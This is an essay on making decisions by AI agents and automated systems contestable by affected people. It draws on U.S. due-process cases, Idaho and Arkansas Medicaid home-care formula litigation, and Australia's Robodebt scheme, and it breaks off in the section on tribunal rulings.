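# Designing AI agent decisions so affected parties can contest them

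## What it takes to contest a decision

Organisations increasingly use AI systems to make and carry out decisions about people. For example, a customer tells an online shop that her kettle arrived with a cracked base and asks for her $30 back. A program built on a language model reads the message, looks up the order, finds that the courier logged the parcel as intact, refuses the refund and closes the request. No employee sees any of it. The customer thinks the refusal is wrong and wants someone to look at her photograph of the crack.

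A system of this kind is an AI agent, meaning that it runs on an AI model and takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund or closing an account, without anyone approving each step. The shop is the deploying organisation, which the agent acts for and which answers for the agent's actions. The customer is an affected party, meaning anyone whose money, work, access, care or reputation changes because of an agent's action. Some affected parties never chose to deal with the agent. If the agent had also emailed the courier firm to accuse a driver of breaking the kettle, that driver would be an outsider, neither the agent's user nor a customer of the shop.

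A customer who contests the refusal argues that it was wrong and that the shop should change it. How much help the customer should get is a fairly new question for companies that run agents, but governments have long faced it when they refuse licences or stop pensions. Courts and legislatures have worked out many of the answers in administrative law, which governs how public authorities make decisions and how courts review them.

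### The parts of a fair procedure

People first need notice, because they cannot challenge a decision they have not heard about. Notice should tell them that the organisation has made a decision, what the decision does and how to challenge it. They also need reasons, which give them something to argue against. A customer who is told only that her claim was "refused" has to guess what evidence would help, but if she is told that "the courier logged the parcel as intact", she knows to send a photograph of the damaged box. She then needs a chance to answer, and an impartial decider to consider her answer, ideally someone who had no hand in the refusal.

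Contesting a decision requires a record of it and a way to have it reviewed. A decision record is what the organisation stores about one decision: the inputs, the rule, the authority for acting, the actions and the name of any reviewer. Much of it can come from the action trace, the time-ordered log of an agent's inputs, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and their results. A review is called reconsideration when the organisation that made the decision carries it out, and external review when an independent body does. Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome.

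Automated decisions go wrong in several ways, and no single element catches them all. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) listed the causes in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, after a workshop of officials, technology companies and advocates. The system may have learned from bad data, or its rules may depart from the law it is supposed to apply. It may hold false information about one person. An official may misread an unclear recommendation. A probabilistic system will also produce some errors even when no one makes a mistake. The kettle customer can correct a false entry about her own parcel, but she has almost no way of discovering from her own case that the software misstates the shop's refund policy. This is one reason Landau and colleagues want the public notified as well as individuals.

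### *Goldberg v. Kelly*

The classic American list of these elements comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The plaintiffs were New York City residents whose welfare payments the city had stopped or was about to stop. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments because he refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction. He said he did not use drugs. The city restored the money the day after he sued, but nothing before the Court showed that anyone had determined whether he used drugs.

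When the suits began, the city could cut off aid with no warning. It then adopted the procedure that the Court judged. A caseworker with doubts about a recipient's eligibility had to discuss them with the recipient before recommending termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, he sent a letter with reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The recipient could send this official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official upheld the cut, the money stopped at once. The recipient could get a full hearing before an independent state officer only after that, with back payment if they won. State rules required that hearing within 10 working days and a decision within 12 more, but officials did not meet these deadlines.

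The city already gave recipients notice, reasons and a review, and the Court found no fault with the notice. But it held the procedure unconstitutional because recipients could not speak to the person deciding, or question the witnesses against them, before the money stopped. Timing was decisive in Justice William Brennan's majority opinion, because ending aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone looking for his next meal is badly placed to fight a bureaucracy. The opinion also found written statements inadequate, because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively. The caseworker who had gathered the case against them could not be relied on to present their side.

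Before stopping payments, the city had to give the recipient timely notice with detailed reasons, hear his evidence and arguments in person, and let him confront the witnesses against him. The recipient could bring a lawyer, but the city did not have to provide one. The decision maker had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the original decision. He had to decide solely on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and to state his reasons and the evidence he relied on, though he did not have to write a full opinion.

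Justice Hugo Black dissented because he thought the majority was making law, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the people. He also objected to the cost. More than nine million Americans were receiving public assistance, and the government would now have to keep paying people it believed ineligible until a hearing was over, with little chance of recovering the money because they had none. He complained that the majority had simply weighed one interest against another, and that nothing indicated "what tomorrow's balance will be".

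### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and its three factors

Six years later, the Court weighed the interests very differently. Eldridge, a disabled worker, had drawn federal benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, gathered reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to say that his disability appeared to have ended. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits stopped after July. He could have asked for reconsideration and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Instead he sued, arguing that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing before his benefits ended.

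Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, rejected the claim for the majority and set out what a court should consider when it decides how much procedure is due:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of extra or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the extra procedure would demand.

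On the private interest, Powell reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on need, so a worker who loses them may have savings, a spouse's earnings or other public aid. On the risk of error, he thought that disability usually turns on physicians' reports and test results, which are easier to present in writing than in speech. The agency also told workers its tentative reasons and let their representatives see the file before it decided. On the burden, the cost of hearings for everyone was unknown, but Powell expected it to be substantial and warned that it might leave less money in the programme for deserving claimants.

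The weak point is the private interest. Powell conceded that a worker could wait more than a year for a final decision. Brennan, now in dissent, noted that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Powell argued that procedure has to fit typical cases, not rare exceptions. That is a reasonable way to write rules if someone has checked what typical cases look like.

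The two sides also disagreed about what appeal statistics show. The take-up rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer changes in whole or in part. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6 per cent among people who appealed after losing at reconsideration. Reversals made up 12.2 per cent of all denials, appealed or not, and 3.3 per cent if those at the quicker reconsideration stage are excluded. The first figure covers only people who persisted. Using either of the lower figures as an error rate assumes that everyone who did not appeal was rightly refused, which no reviewer had checked. Powell called such figures relevant but not controlling, in part because claimants could add evidence as their cases proceeded. In fiscal 1973, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of appealed cases involved fresh medical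 examinations, so a reversal did not always mean that the first official had misjudged the file.

### A small refund and a lost livelihood

Commentators often boil the three factors down to a cost-benefit inequality. On this reading an organisation owes a person an extra safeguard when

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability of a wrong decision, L is the loss that a wrong decision causes, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case. One online copy of the opinion, on a Louisiana State University site, even carries the editor's heading "The Court uses Cost Benefit Analysis to Limit Goldberg Hearing Rights". The inequality is a gloss. Powell did write that the cost of a safeguard may at some point outweigh its benefit, but he gave no formula, and he denied that financial cost alone decides the matter. He also described the essence of due process as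 something no sum can cancel: a person facing serious loss must have notice of the case against him and an opportunity to meet it.

The arithmetic is still useful as a first pass. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly refuses 10 of every 100 requests like the kettle customer's, and a hearing with a trained employee would reduce this to 4. The hearing then saves 0.06 × $30, or $1.80 per case, so the shop should not hold it if it costs $25. A sentence of reasons and a button for uploading a photograph might prevent only 2 errors in 100, but that is worth 60 cents per case, which is more than they cost.

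Suppose a self-employed cleaner finds all her work through one platform, and its agent closes her account after a client accuses her of theft. If she earns $600 a week and needs ten weeks to get the closure reversed, a mistake costs her $6,000, and the same improvement in accuracy is worth $360 per case. Half an hour of a competent reviewer's time costs much less than that. The kettle dispute depends on a photograph and a delivery log, much as Eldridge's case depended on medical reports. To resolve the theft accusation, however, someone must decide whom to believe, and the *Goldberg* majority thought written submissions wholly unsatisfactory for questions of credibility.

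The platform probably would not have to leave a cleaner accused of theft working in people's homes until a hearing. Even under *Goldberg*, officials may sometimes act first and hear the person later when delay threatens the public, as when they seize spoiled food. *Mathews* also describes a middle course that the Court had approved for dismissed federal employees. Before dismissal, they received notice, a copy of the charge, time to reply in writing and a chance to appear in person, with a full evidentiary hearing afterwards. For the cleaner, a short suspension with the accusation in writing and a prompt conversation would come close to this. The $6,000 does not include the rent she misses in week five, and as with Eldridge's foreclosure, reversing the decision may not undo the resulting loss.

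### Holding a decision to its reasons

Reasons help a person respond to a decision, and in American administrative law they also limit how the authority can later defend it. This rule is named after Chenery, a dispute over a utility holding company whose managers bought its preferred stock, openly and without fraud, while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission refused to let the managers convert those shares on the same terms as other holders, relying on court precedents that it believed barred managers from such trading. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that the precedents did not bar it and refused to let the order stand. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result on the basis of the statute and its own experience. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947).

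The Court explained that judges must assess an agency's action "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency", and that the agency must state those grounds clearly enough for a court to understand them without guessing. As Lawson and Postell (2023) put it, an agency may defend a decision only on grounds it relied on when making it. Congress and lower courts get more latitude than agencies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that lower courts' judgments can stand despite bad reasoning.

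In the kettle example, the shop refuses because the courier logged the parcel as intact. When the customer sends her photograph, the shop replies that she complained too late. That may be true, but under the rule the shop could not switch to this reason and declare the original refusal sound. It would have to withdraw the first decision and issue a new one, with new notice and a new chance to answer. This is possible only if the shop stored the reason when the agent acted. An explanation that the agent composes a month later, in response to the complaint, may be a new ground, however plausible it sounds.

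English law is less demanding. The common law, which judges develop without a statute, imposes no general duty on public authorities to give reasons. Fairness may still require reasons in particular circumstances, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). The court relied mainly on *Doody*, in which prisoners serving life for murder challenged the minimum terms that the Home Secretary had set for them. Without his reasoning, a prisoner had virtually no means of telling whether the decision had gone wrong. According to Oxford University Press's *Reasons*, the House of Lords quashed the decisions and required the Home Secretary to let prisoners make written representations first and to disclose his reasoning, including any reason for departing from the judges' recommendation.

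In the Dover case, a council committee approved 521 homes in a protected landscape, although its own planning officers had advised a limit of 365. The officers thought landscaping would do little to hide the development. The committee assumed it would work and never said why. Environmental regulations already required the committee to publish its main reasons, so the Court did not strictly need to comment on the common law, but it did so deliberately and after full argument. In the years after granting permission, the council made no attempt to write its reasons down. The Court doubted that anyone could now reconstruct them from the minutes, and it quashed the permission.

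Two points from *Dover* also apply to agents. First, the challenger, CPRE Kent, was a campaign group rather than the applicant for permission, and the Court accepted that many people besides the applicant may have a legitimate interest in whether a planning decision is lawful. Outsiders affected by an agent's decision are in a similar position. Second, the Court answered the complaint that giving reasons burdens busy decision-makers by saying that a committee needs rational grounds anyway, so the only extra task is disclosing them.

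### Explanation, justification and recourse

That answer assumes that the decision-maker has grounds it can disclose, but people often offer an explanation of an AI system's decision instead. An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives the rule, facts and authority that make it acceptable. "The model gave your claim a high fraud score, mainly because your account is new" is an explanation. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't help the customer contest the decision, since no term of sale denies refunds to new customers. "Our policy excludes damage reported after 30 days, and you reported this on day 41" is at least an attempt at a justification, and she can reply that she wrote on day 12.

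Landau and colleagues treat contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively, as more than transparency or explanation. They add that "explanation" may mean different things in machine-learning research and in law. In their example from medical care, the legal standard is "medical necessity" and the software weighs a fixed set of factors. A patient must be free to argue that care is necessary on grounds outside those factors, because otherwise the program has replaced the law. They also want a system to be able to reproduce a decision from the same inputs when someone challenges it, which requires careful records of software versions. This will often be hard for agents whose outputs vary from run to run, so a stored trace of what happened may have to serve instead.

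Recourse, unlike contesting a decision, means accepting the decision as correct and changing one's own circumstances to get a better one next time. A shop that advises the customer to photograph future parcels on the doorstep is offering recourse. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a customer whose kettle really did arrive broken. An organisation that offers only recourse won't find out which of its refusals were mistakes.

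### Companies and due process

The American rules on procedural due process described above constrain what Powell calls "governmental decisions" that deprive people of liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment covers federal bodies, and the Fourteenth covers the states. These rules do not generally apply when a shop refuses a refund or a platform closes an account. They can apply to a private dispute if a public official is involved. In one precedent Powell discusses, a private party used a court to take goods from another, and due process applied because a court clerk had authorised the seizure. Most corporate decisions involve no such official authorisation.

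Companies' obligations therefore come from contracts and particular statutes, including Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a few newer American state laws on automated decisions. *Challenging the Machine*, a Lawfare article on the same 2024 workshop, likewise says that the Constitution requires contestability across much of government, while the workshop's recommendations are guidance for the private sector, alongside existing law.

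Several scholars think companies should owe more. They build on Danielle Citron's 2008 idea of technological due process. Citron argued, in the summary given by Abiri (2026) in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, that automation upends traditional procedural safeguards, so decisions and rules that officials make through code need safeguards suited to code. She was writing about public administration. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban extend the inquiry to private firms, where they also see merit in an individual right to contest AI decisions as a way of serving due process values. American proposals have mostly favoured audits and impact assessments of whole systems, but a good audit result does little for a person whose case the system got wrong. Kaminski and Urban also show that contest procedures run by private firms are not new. The Fair Credit Billing Act, for example, has long set out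 how cardholders can dispute a charge.

Abiri's argument starts from the power of platforms and AI providers to set rules on speech, access and opportunity. People experience these rules much like law, and accept them more readily when they get reasons they can follow and a credible review. But Abiri also takes seriously the legal scholar Rory Van Loo's point that no amount of fair procedure can give a company the authority that comes from the consent of the governed. An appeal route can make the cleaner's suspension less arbitrary, though it leaves open whether one platform should control all her work.

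The main objections concern flexibility and cost. Powell, quoting an earlier opinion, warned against the "wholesale transplantation" of court procedure into agencies, and a shop is even less like a court than an agency is. Companies change their products and policies constantly, and a dissatisfied customer can buy her next kettle elsewhere. But the *Mathews* factors are flexible too, and they require very little of the shop. The freedom to leave also doesn't help the cleaner, who has nowhere else to go, or the courier's driver, who was never a customer.

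The harder objection to letting people contest decisions is cost. An agent can refuse a claim for a few cents, while a competent human reviewer costs about as much as before, and people can now use AI to write appeals as cheaply as companies use it to refuse claims. Landau and colleagues already list floods of machine-written submissions to government as a research topic. Cost is an argument against promising everyone a hearing, but a much weaker one against notifying people, storing the reason for a decision, and letting them submit evidence such as a photograph, because the agent has already handled most of the information these require.

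## Home-care hours cut by formula in Idaho and Arkansas

Software can record every step of a decision, but the record doesn't help the person affected unless someone shows it to her. Idaho and Arkansas used formulas to decide how much home care disabled people would get through Medicaid, the state-run American public health insurance for people with low incomes. The formulas were far simpler than the models behind today's AI agents, and anyone with a calculator could have checked them. People still could not find out why their care had been cut, and they sued.

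### How Idaho calculated a budget

Idaho's programme serves adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for a place in an institution but choose to live at home or in the community. It had 3,288 participants in July 2013. Each year the state's Department of Health and Welfare sets each participant a budget that caps spending on services such as nursing, transport and delivered meals.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the calculation. An assessor visits the participant, interviews a guardian or relative and reads the medical records. She then ticks boxes on an inventory of needs about six pages long. For toileting, she chooses between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". She copies the answers into a computer form, and the software attaches a dollar amount to each. The budget B is a sum:

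B = c + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

where c is a constant from which the calculation starts and each a is the amount, positive or negative, for one answer. For a claimant known as K.C., c was $24,476.75 in 2011–12. Her age took off $3,190.68 and her living situation added $8,881.87, which made $30,167.94 before the software counted her other answers.

The department had changed the formula in July 2011, saying it wanted to capture people's living situations. Until then the constant had been $54,965.65, according to the federal appeal ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Smith and Clifton, 2015). The department also changed the other weights and stopped counting a need for help with mobility. K.C.'s extra $8,881.87 covers less than a third of the drop in the constant, though the other changes affected her total too. Many budgets fell that autumn, by as much as 42 per cent according to the claimants' complaint,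 which Courthouse News quoted.

### What the notices left out

In its 2011 notices, the department mentioned the inventory and a review of the case file, then wrote "your individual budget is calculated to be", followed by a dollar figure. It gave no reason for a decrease. One of the claimants' lawyers told Courthouse News that officials refused to show anyone the formula until the lawsuit. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the claimants, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* case page that the department called its reasons "trade secrets".

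Suppose a participant's budget falls from $40,000 to $30,000. There are three kinds of error she might want to contest:

- **A wrong input.** The assessor ticked "assistance" with toileting, but the participant needs total support. To find this, she needs her completed inventories for both years and the source of each changed answer. She can then send a doctor's letter.
- **A misapplied rule.** The assessor had the right facts but added up the scores wrongly, or read "total support" more narrowly than her instructions allow. The participant needs the worksheets, the amounts for each answer and the instructions, so that she can redo the calculation.
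- **A bad rule.** The facts and the arithmetic are right, but the formula gives her too little, perhaps because it no longer counts mobility. She needs the old and new formulas, the data and tests behind them, and someone with the power to change them. Her own file will contain almost none of this.

A notice that gives only the $30,000 figure doesn't help with any of these. She can't tell whether the department has changed its formula or thinks her needs have changed. If it changed the formula, she may waste weeks collecting medical evidence.

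The department tried to improve the notice. Its 2012 draft explained in general terms how the department calculated budgets and attached the participant's own inventory and calculation. That would have helped people find wrong inputs, but Judge B. Lynn Winmill rejected the draft because it did not explain why a budget had changed. He rejected another draft in 2014. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance* quotes his objection that the notice "does not explain which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget".

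A further draft in 2016 came closer. It had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change. Winmill thought this was enough if she had watched the participant and described the improvement, for example in his ability to dress himself. But if she had relied on someone else's comments or on a document, she could tick the same box without saying so, and the participant would not know what to rebut. Winmill suggested separate boxes for observing and verifying, with a line for explaining the verification.

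The department also argued that it did not have to give people these reasons when it set a budget, because a budget took no services away by itself. Smith and Clifton answered that the budget capped what participants could receive, so lowering it took away their right to the same level of services. The department pointed out that it reassessed everyone each year and that people could recover money on appeal. The judges replied that a state cannot shrink an entitlement by pointing to its own procedure for changing it, and that people need notice to prepare an appeal. They required the notice to have enough detail for a person to "prepare a responsive defense".

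### The data behind Idaho's formula

The lawsuit also let the claimants examine the rule itself. To build the formula, the department started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems. Other records were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them, about a fifth of the original set. Nobody at the department worked out at the time why the software had rejected the rest, but a later analysis found that they lacked crucial assessment data.

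The department replied that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample. That would answer the objection if the missing records resembled the others, but the department's own analyst found that the sample had substantially too few records from one region, where record-keeping had been in transition. The District Court also reasoned that so many known errors suggested further unknown errors and a lack of quality control.

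A programme manager estimated that about 15 per cent of the roughly 3,600 participants, or about 540 people, might need more than their calculated budget. The analyst put the share at up to 10 per cent, or about 360 people. The department countered that the average participant spent less than the authorised amount. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". The department knew it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little. The manager said lawyers had advised the department to stop testing during the litigation.

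Before the department abolished reconsideration, staff who reviewed the formula's figures raised 62 per cent of the budgets. Like the reversal rate in *Mathews*, this rate can't be assumed to hold for everyone, but it gives reason to doubt the formula and makes abolishing the review look like a poor choice.

Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their property, violating due process. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix it, so he told the department to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly.

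Winmill was more sympathetic to the state's point that money is limited. He dismissed the claim that capping the claimants' budgets was discriminatory, writing that "No state entitlement comes without budgetary limitations". He also refused to rule that every cut made for budgetary reasons put people at serious risk of ending up in an institution. Idaho could limit spending, but it had to divide the money by a reliable method and let people challenge the result.

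### Who could use an appeal

The department's remaining appeal process began with an informal review by one of two programme managers. They could raise a budget only to protect the participant's "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. One manager said she relied on her own judgment. If she refused an increase, the participant was told of the refusal but not why. A hearing officer could uphold the decision or send it back, but could not raise the budget.

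Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and 859 had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for participants, testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and that none could handle an appeal without help. The hearing alone usually took two to four hours, after many more hours of gathering documents. When the claimants' lawyers asked how the department made sure that such people's appeals got filed if nobody volunteered to help, the programme manager said she was not aware that it did anything.

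The District Court ordered the department to define "health and safety" in writing and to say what documents would prove it. Applying the *Mathews* factors, Winmill thought that clear standards would recover some of their cost by shortening hearings. He also required a plan to get a firm commitment from a competent helper for each participant before the department confirmed a cut. Even if an organisation's notices are perfect, it may hear only from people who can read them and have time to respond.

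### Vendors' secrets

Much of the information that participants needed belonged to private companies. Part of the Idaho assessment came from the SIB-R, a booklet of about 20 pages. Assessors scored abilities such as eating and fine motor skills across 13 pages, then copied the scores to a worksheet by hand and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at specific questions and answers but could not copy them, and the department kept the booklet out of appeal hearings.

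The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared that it would lose sales and that people would prepare their answers in advance. The District Court weighed these interests against the risk of clerical and substantive mistakes. It found that the ban violated due process, since a participant could not prove an error in a booklet that the hearing officer never saw. The publisher could protect itself with a court order restricting use of the material, and participants would usually need only the scoring pages and worksheets. In a partial settlement, the department also agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget-setting methods.

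Idaho then planned to replace the SIB-R with another assessment, the SIS-A. It proposed to give participants much more than before, namely every item, their score on it, the scoring key and an account of how the scores became a budget, and to withhold only the user's manual. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused to let it withhold the manual. Only the manual contained the instructions on what assessors should consider when scoring an item such as "interacting with community members". Without it, a participant could see her score and disagree with it but could not show that the assessor had departed from the instructions.

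The vendor, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, would not let participants have the manual "under any circumstances", although it sold copies on its public website. The department offered a reassessment by a different assessor, but Magistrate Judge Candy Dale doubted this would do more than postpone the problem. She did not rule out a compromise in which independent assessors with access to the manual would help participants challenge their results.

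This dispute delayed the whole reform. According to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), the department agreed to finish a fair budget system by 2020, then missed a final deadline of 2022. The court confirmed its ruling on the manual in March 2024 and later agreed to appoint a special master, an outside expert who reports to the judge, to help find a new assessment. In September 2025 the state was still holding public sessions on how to choose one. Settling what participants could see would have been much easier before the state signed the vendor's contract.

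Teachers in Houston, Texas, could contest even less than participants in Idaho, who could at least dispute the assessor's description of them. The teachers' employer used an algorithm to score their performance and ended contracts based on the scores. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) describes how seven teachers and their union argued that this breached their right to due process. The company behind the algorithm claimed its equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions as trade secrets. Teachers could not recompute their own scores, so they could not tell whether a low score reflected their teaching, another pupil's record in their file or a programming mistake.

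### How Arkansas lost, and what it kept

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to set how many hours of help with daily living a person needed, commonly up to 56 a week, according to the legal database Midpage. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into one called ARChoices and began to set hours with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. According to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), the algorithm sorted people into categories using about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments, such as fever, weight loss and ventilator use. Each category had a fixed number of hours, which nurses could not adjust.

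Errors are harder to notice with categories than with Idaho's running sum. One wrong answer might change nothing, or it might move a person into another category and cut many of her hours at once. To check the result, she would need to know the boundaries between categories as well as her own answers.

Federal judge Marshall recorded in an early order that Arkansas had cut the care of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. Recipients who sued in state court in January 2017 alleged an average cut of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours of care a week from eight hours a day to about four and a half. The recipients described going without food, sitting in soiled clothes and facing a higher risk of falls. One of their lawyers estimated in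 *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the programme's 8,000 recipients faced cuts.

Arkansas's main defence was consistency. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that federal officials approved the merged programme on the understanding that it would use an "objective tool". The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that when the department later faced a ban on the algorithm, a federal official wrote that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The defence has some merit. Two nurses may give similar people different hours, and a nurse's unexplained judgment is no easier to contest than the Idaho manager's view of "health and safety". People can at least check a fixed formula if the state publishes it. But a mistake in the formula affects everyone with the same answers, and Arkansas had taken away the nurse's power to correct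 it.

Arkansas lost on a narrower ground, so its courts did not settle that argument. State law required the department to give public notice before adopting a rule, and its notice had not disclosed the new method. The department replied that it had substantially complied, that recipients knew about the change anyway, and that they should have used its appeal process first. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court rejected these arguments and upheld a temporary order protecting the claimants. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had properly adopted the rule.

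The department responded with an emergency rule. Griffen held the department in contempt (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*), but the Supreme Court overturned that order. Recipients told legislators about their lost hours. The chairman of the subcommittee reviewing the permanent rules assured them that the algorithm was "not the system we want", but declared the rules approved, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), published by Justia, records that the trial court lifted its ban once the department had followed the correct procedure, and that the Supreme Court dismissed the remaining appeal as moot. The lawsuit had forced the state to defend its rule in public, which no appeal over one person's hours would have done. But it did not establish that the rule was bad, and recipients still had to find any wrong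 answers in their files themselves.

Arkansas later adopted a different computerised assessment, which found a recipient named Elder ineligible. The department ended her participation on March 25, 2019, the day it received her letter of appeal, according to the radio station KHOZ. Similar disputes continue in other states. In May 2026, Legal Aid of Nebraska announced a lawsuit over another algorithm that cuts home care, on behalf of Nicholas Bessey, a man with developmental disabilities (*Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*, 2026).

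## Why Robodebt continued while debtors won appeals

Home-care recipients in Idaho and Arkansas had to sue before they could examine the formulas used to cut their care. Australians had an easier way to dispute welfare debts calculated by computer under the scheme known as Robodebt, which began in July 2015. They could appeal to an independent tribunal, and hundreds of them won. From 2016, tribunal members repeatedly ruled that the government's method did not show that anyone owed money, but the government kept using it until November 2019.

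### How averaging created a debt

A person's right to Australian income support depends on what they earned in each fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, while the tax office held employers' totals for the year. The Federal Court judge Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the department spread the tax office's figure evenly over a period to get an assumed income for each fortnight, a method called income averaging. It then compared this assumed income with what the person had reported.

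Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13. She reports, truthfully, that she now earns nothing. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year:

13 × A$1,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

The software compares this A$500 with the zero income she reported in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500. Suppose, for simplicity, that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$500 would have cut her benefits by A$200 a fortnight, so the department concludes that it overpaid her by 13 × A$200, or A$2,600, when she actually owes nothing.

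Like Idaho's formula, averaging was a bad rule. It is reliable only when pay is steady, and people who claim benefits for part of a year have often had unsteady pay. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and then usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of regular income. In an internal government analysis in 2014, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Government lawyers warned the same year that such debts might not comply with the legislation. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging and promised no change in how officials assessed income.

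### Proving that a debt did not exist

Someone who claims another person owes money normally has to prove it. Under Robodebt, a mismatch between two figures was enough for the department to ask the recipient for an explanation, and if she did not send enough information, it declared a debt. The woman in the example would have had to show that she earned her A$13,000 before she claimed benefits, perhaps by finding old payslips or asking a former employer for records. The department looked back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed papers more than five years old.

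In the department's 2015 pilot, run first with 1,000 recipients and then with 1,600, about 60 per cent did not respond to its attempts to contact them. The budget had assumed a much lower figure. A person may fail to reply because she has moved, is ill or cannot find her payslips, and none of these is evidence that she earned A$500 a fortnight. From 2017–18 to 2019–20, the department used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of its debt calculations.

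Officials defended averaging as a "last resort". The department's chief counsel argued that a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available at the time, since recipients had been free to supply better evidence. The Commission replied that even the best available evidence must be capable of supporting the decision. An annual total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, even when there is little other evidence.

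In early 2017, after heavy public criticism, the minister added a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. The step did not change the averaging rule, so the resulting debts were no more lawful than before.

The department collected the money by reducing later benefits, taking tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. It also hired debt collectors on commission. Holmes later recommended that officials generally stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it. The *Goldberg* majority was similarly concerned about the harm people suffer while waiting for a decision.

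### The sums involved

According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

The scheme did not even save money. Ministers had budgeted to save A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The Commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme at about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

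In 2021 the government settled a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a large group, for about A$112 million. The Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss, or ask for an individual assessment. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

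About 116,000 people had registered for the second settlement when Beach ruled, whereas the first had not required registration. One objector warned that many of those affected were vulnerable and would not realise they had to register. Any remedy that begins with an appeal has the same problem, because it depends on people realising they have to act.

### What happened to the tribunal's rulings

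Recipients could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions independently and could replace them. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that income averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence to calculate a debt. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year.

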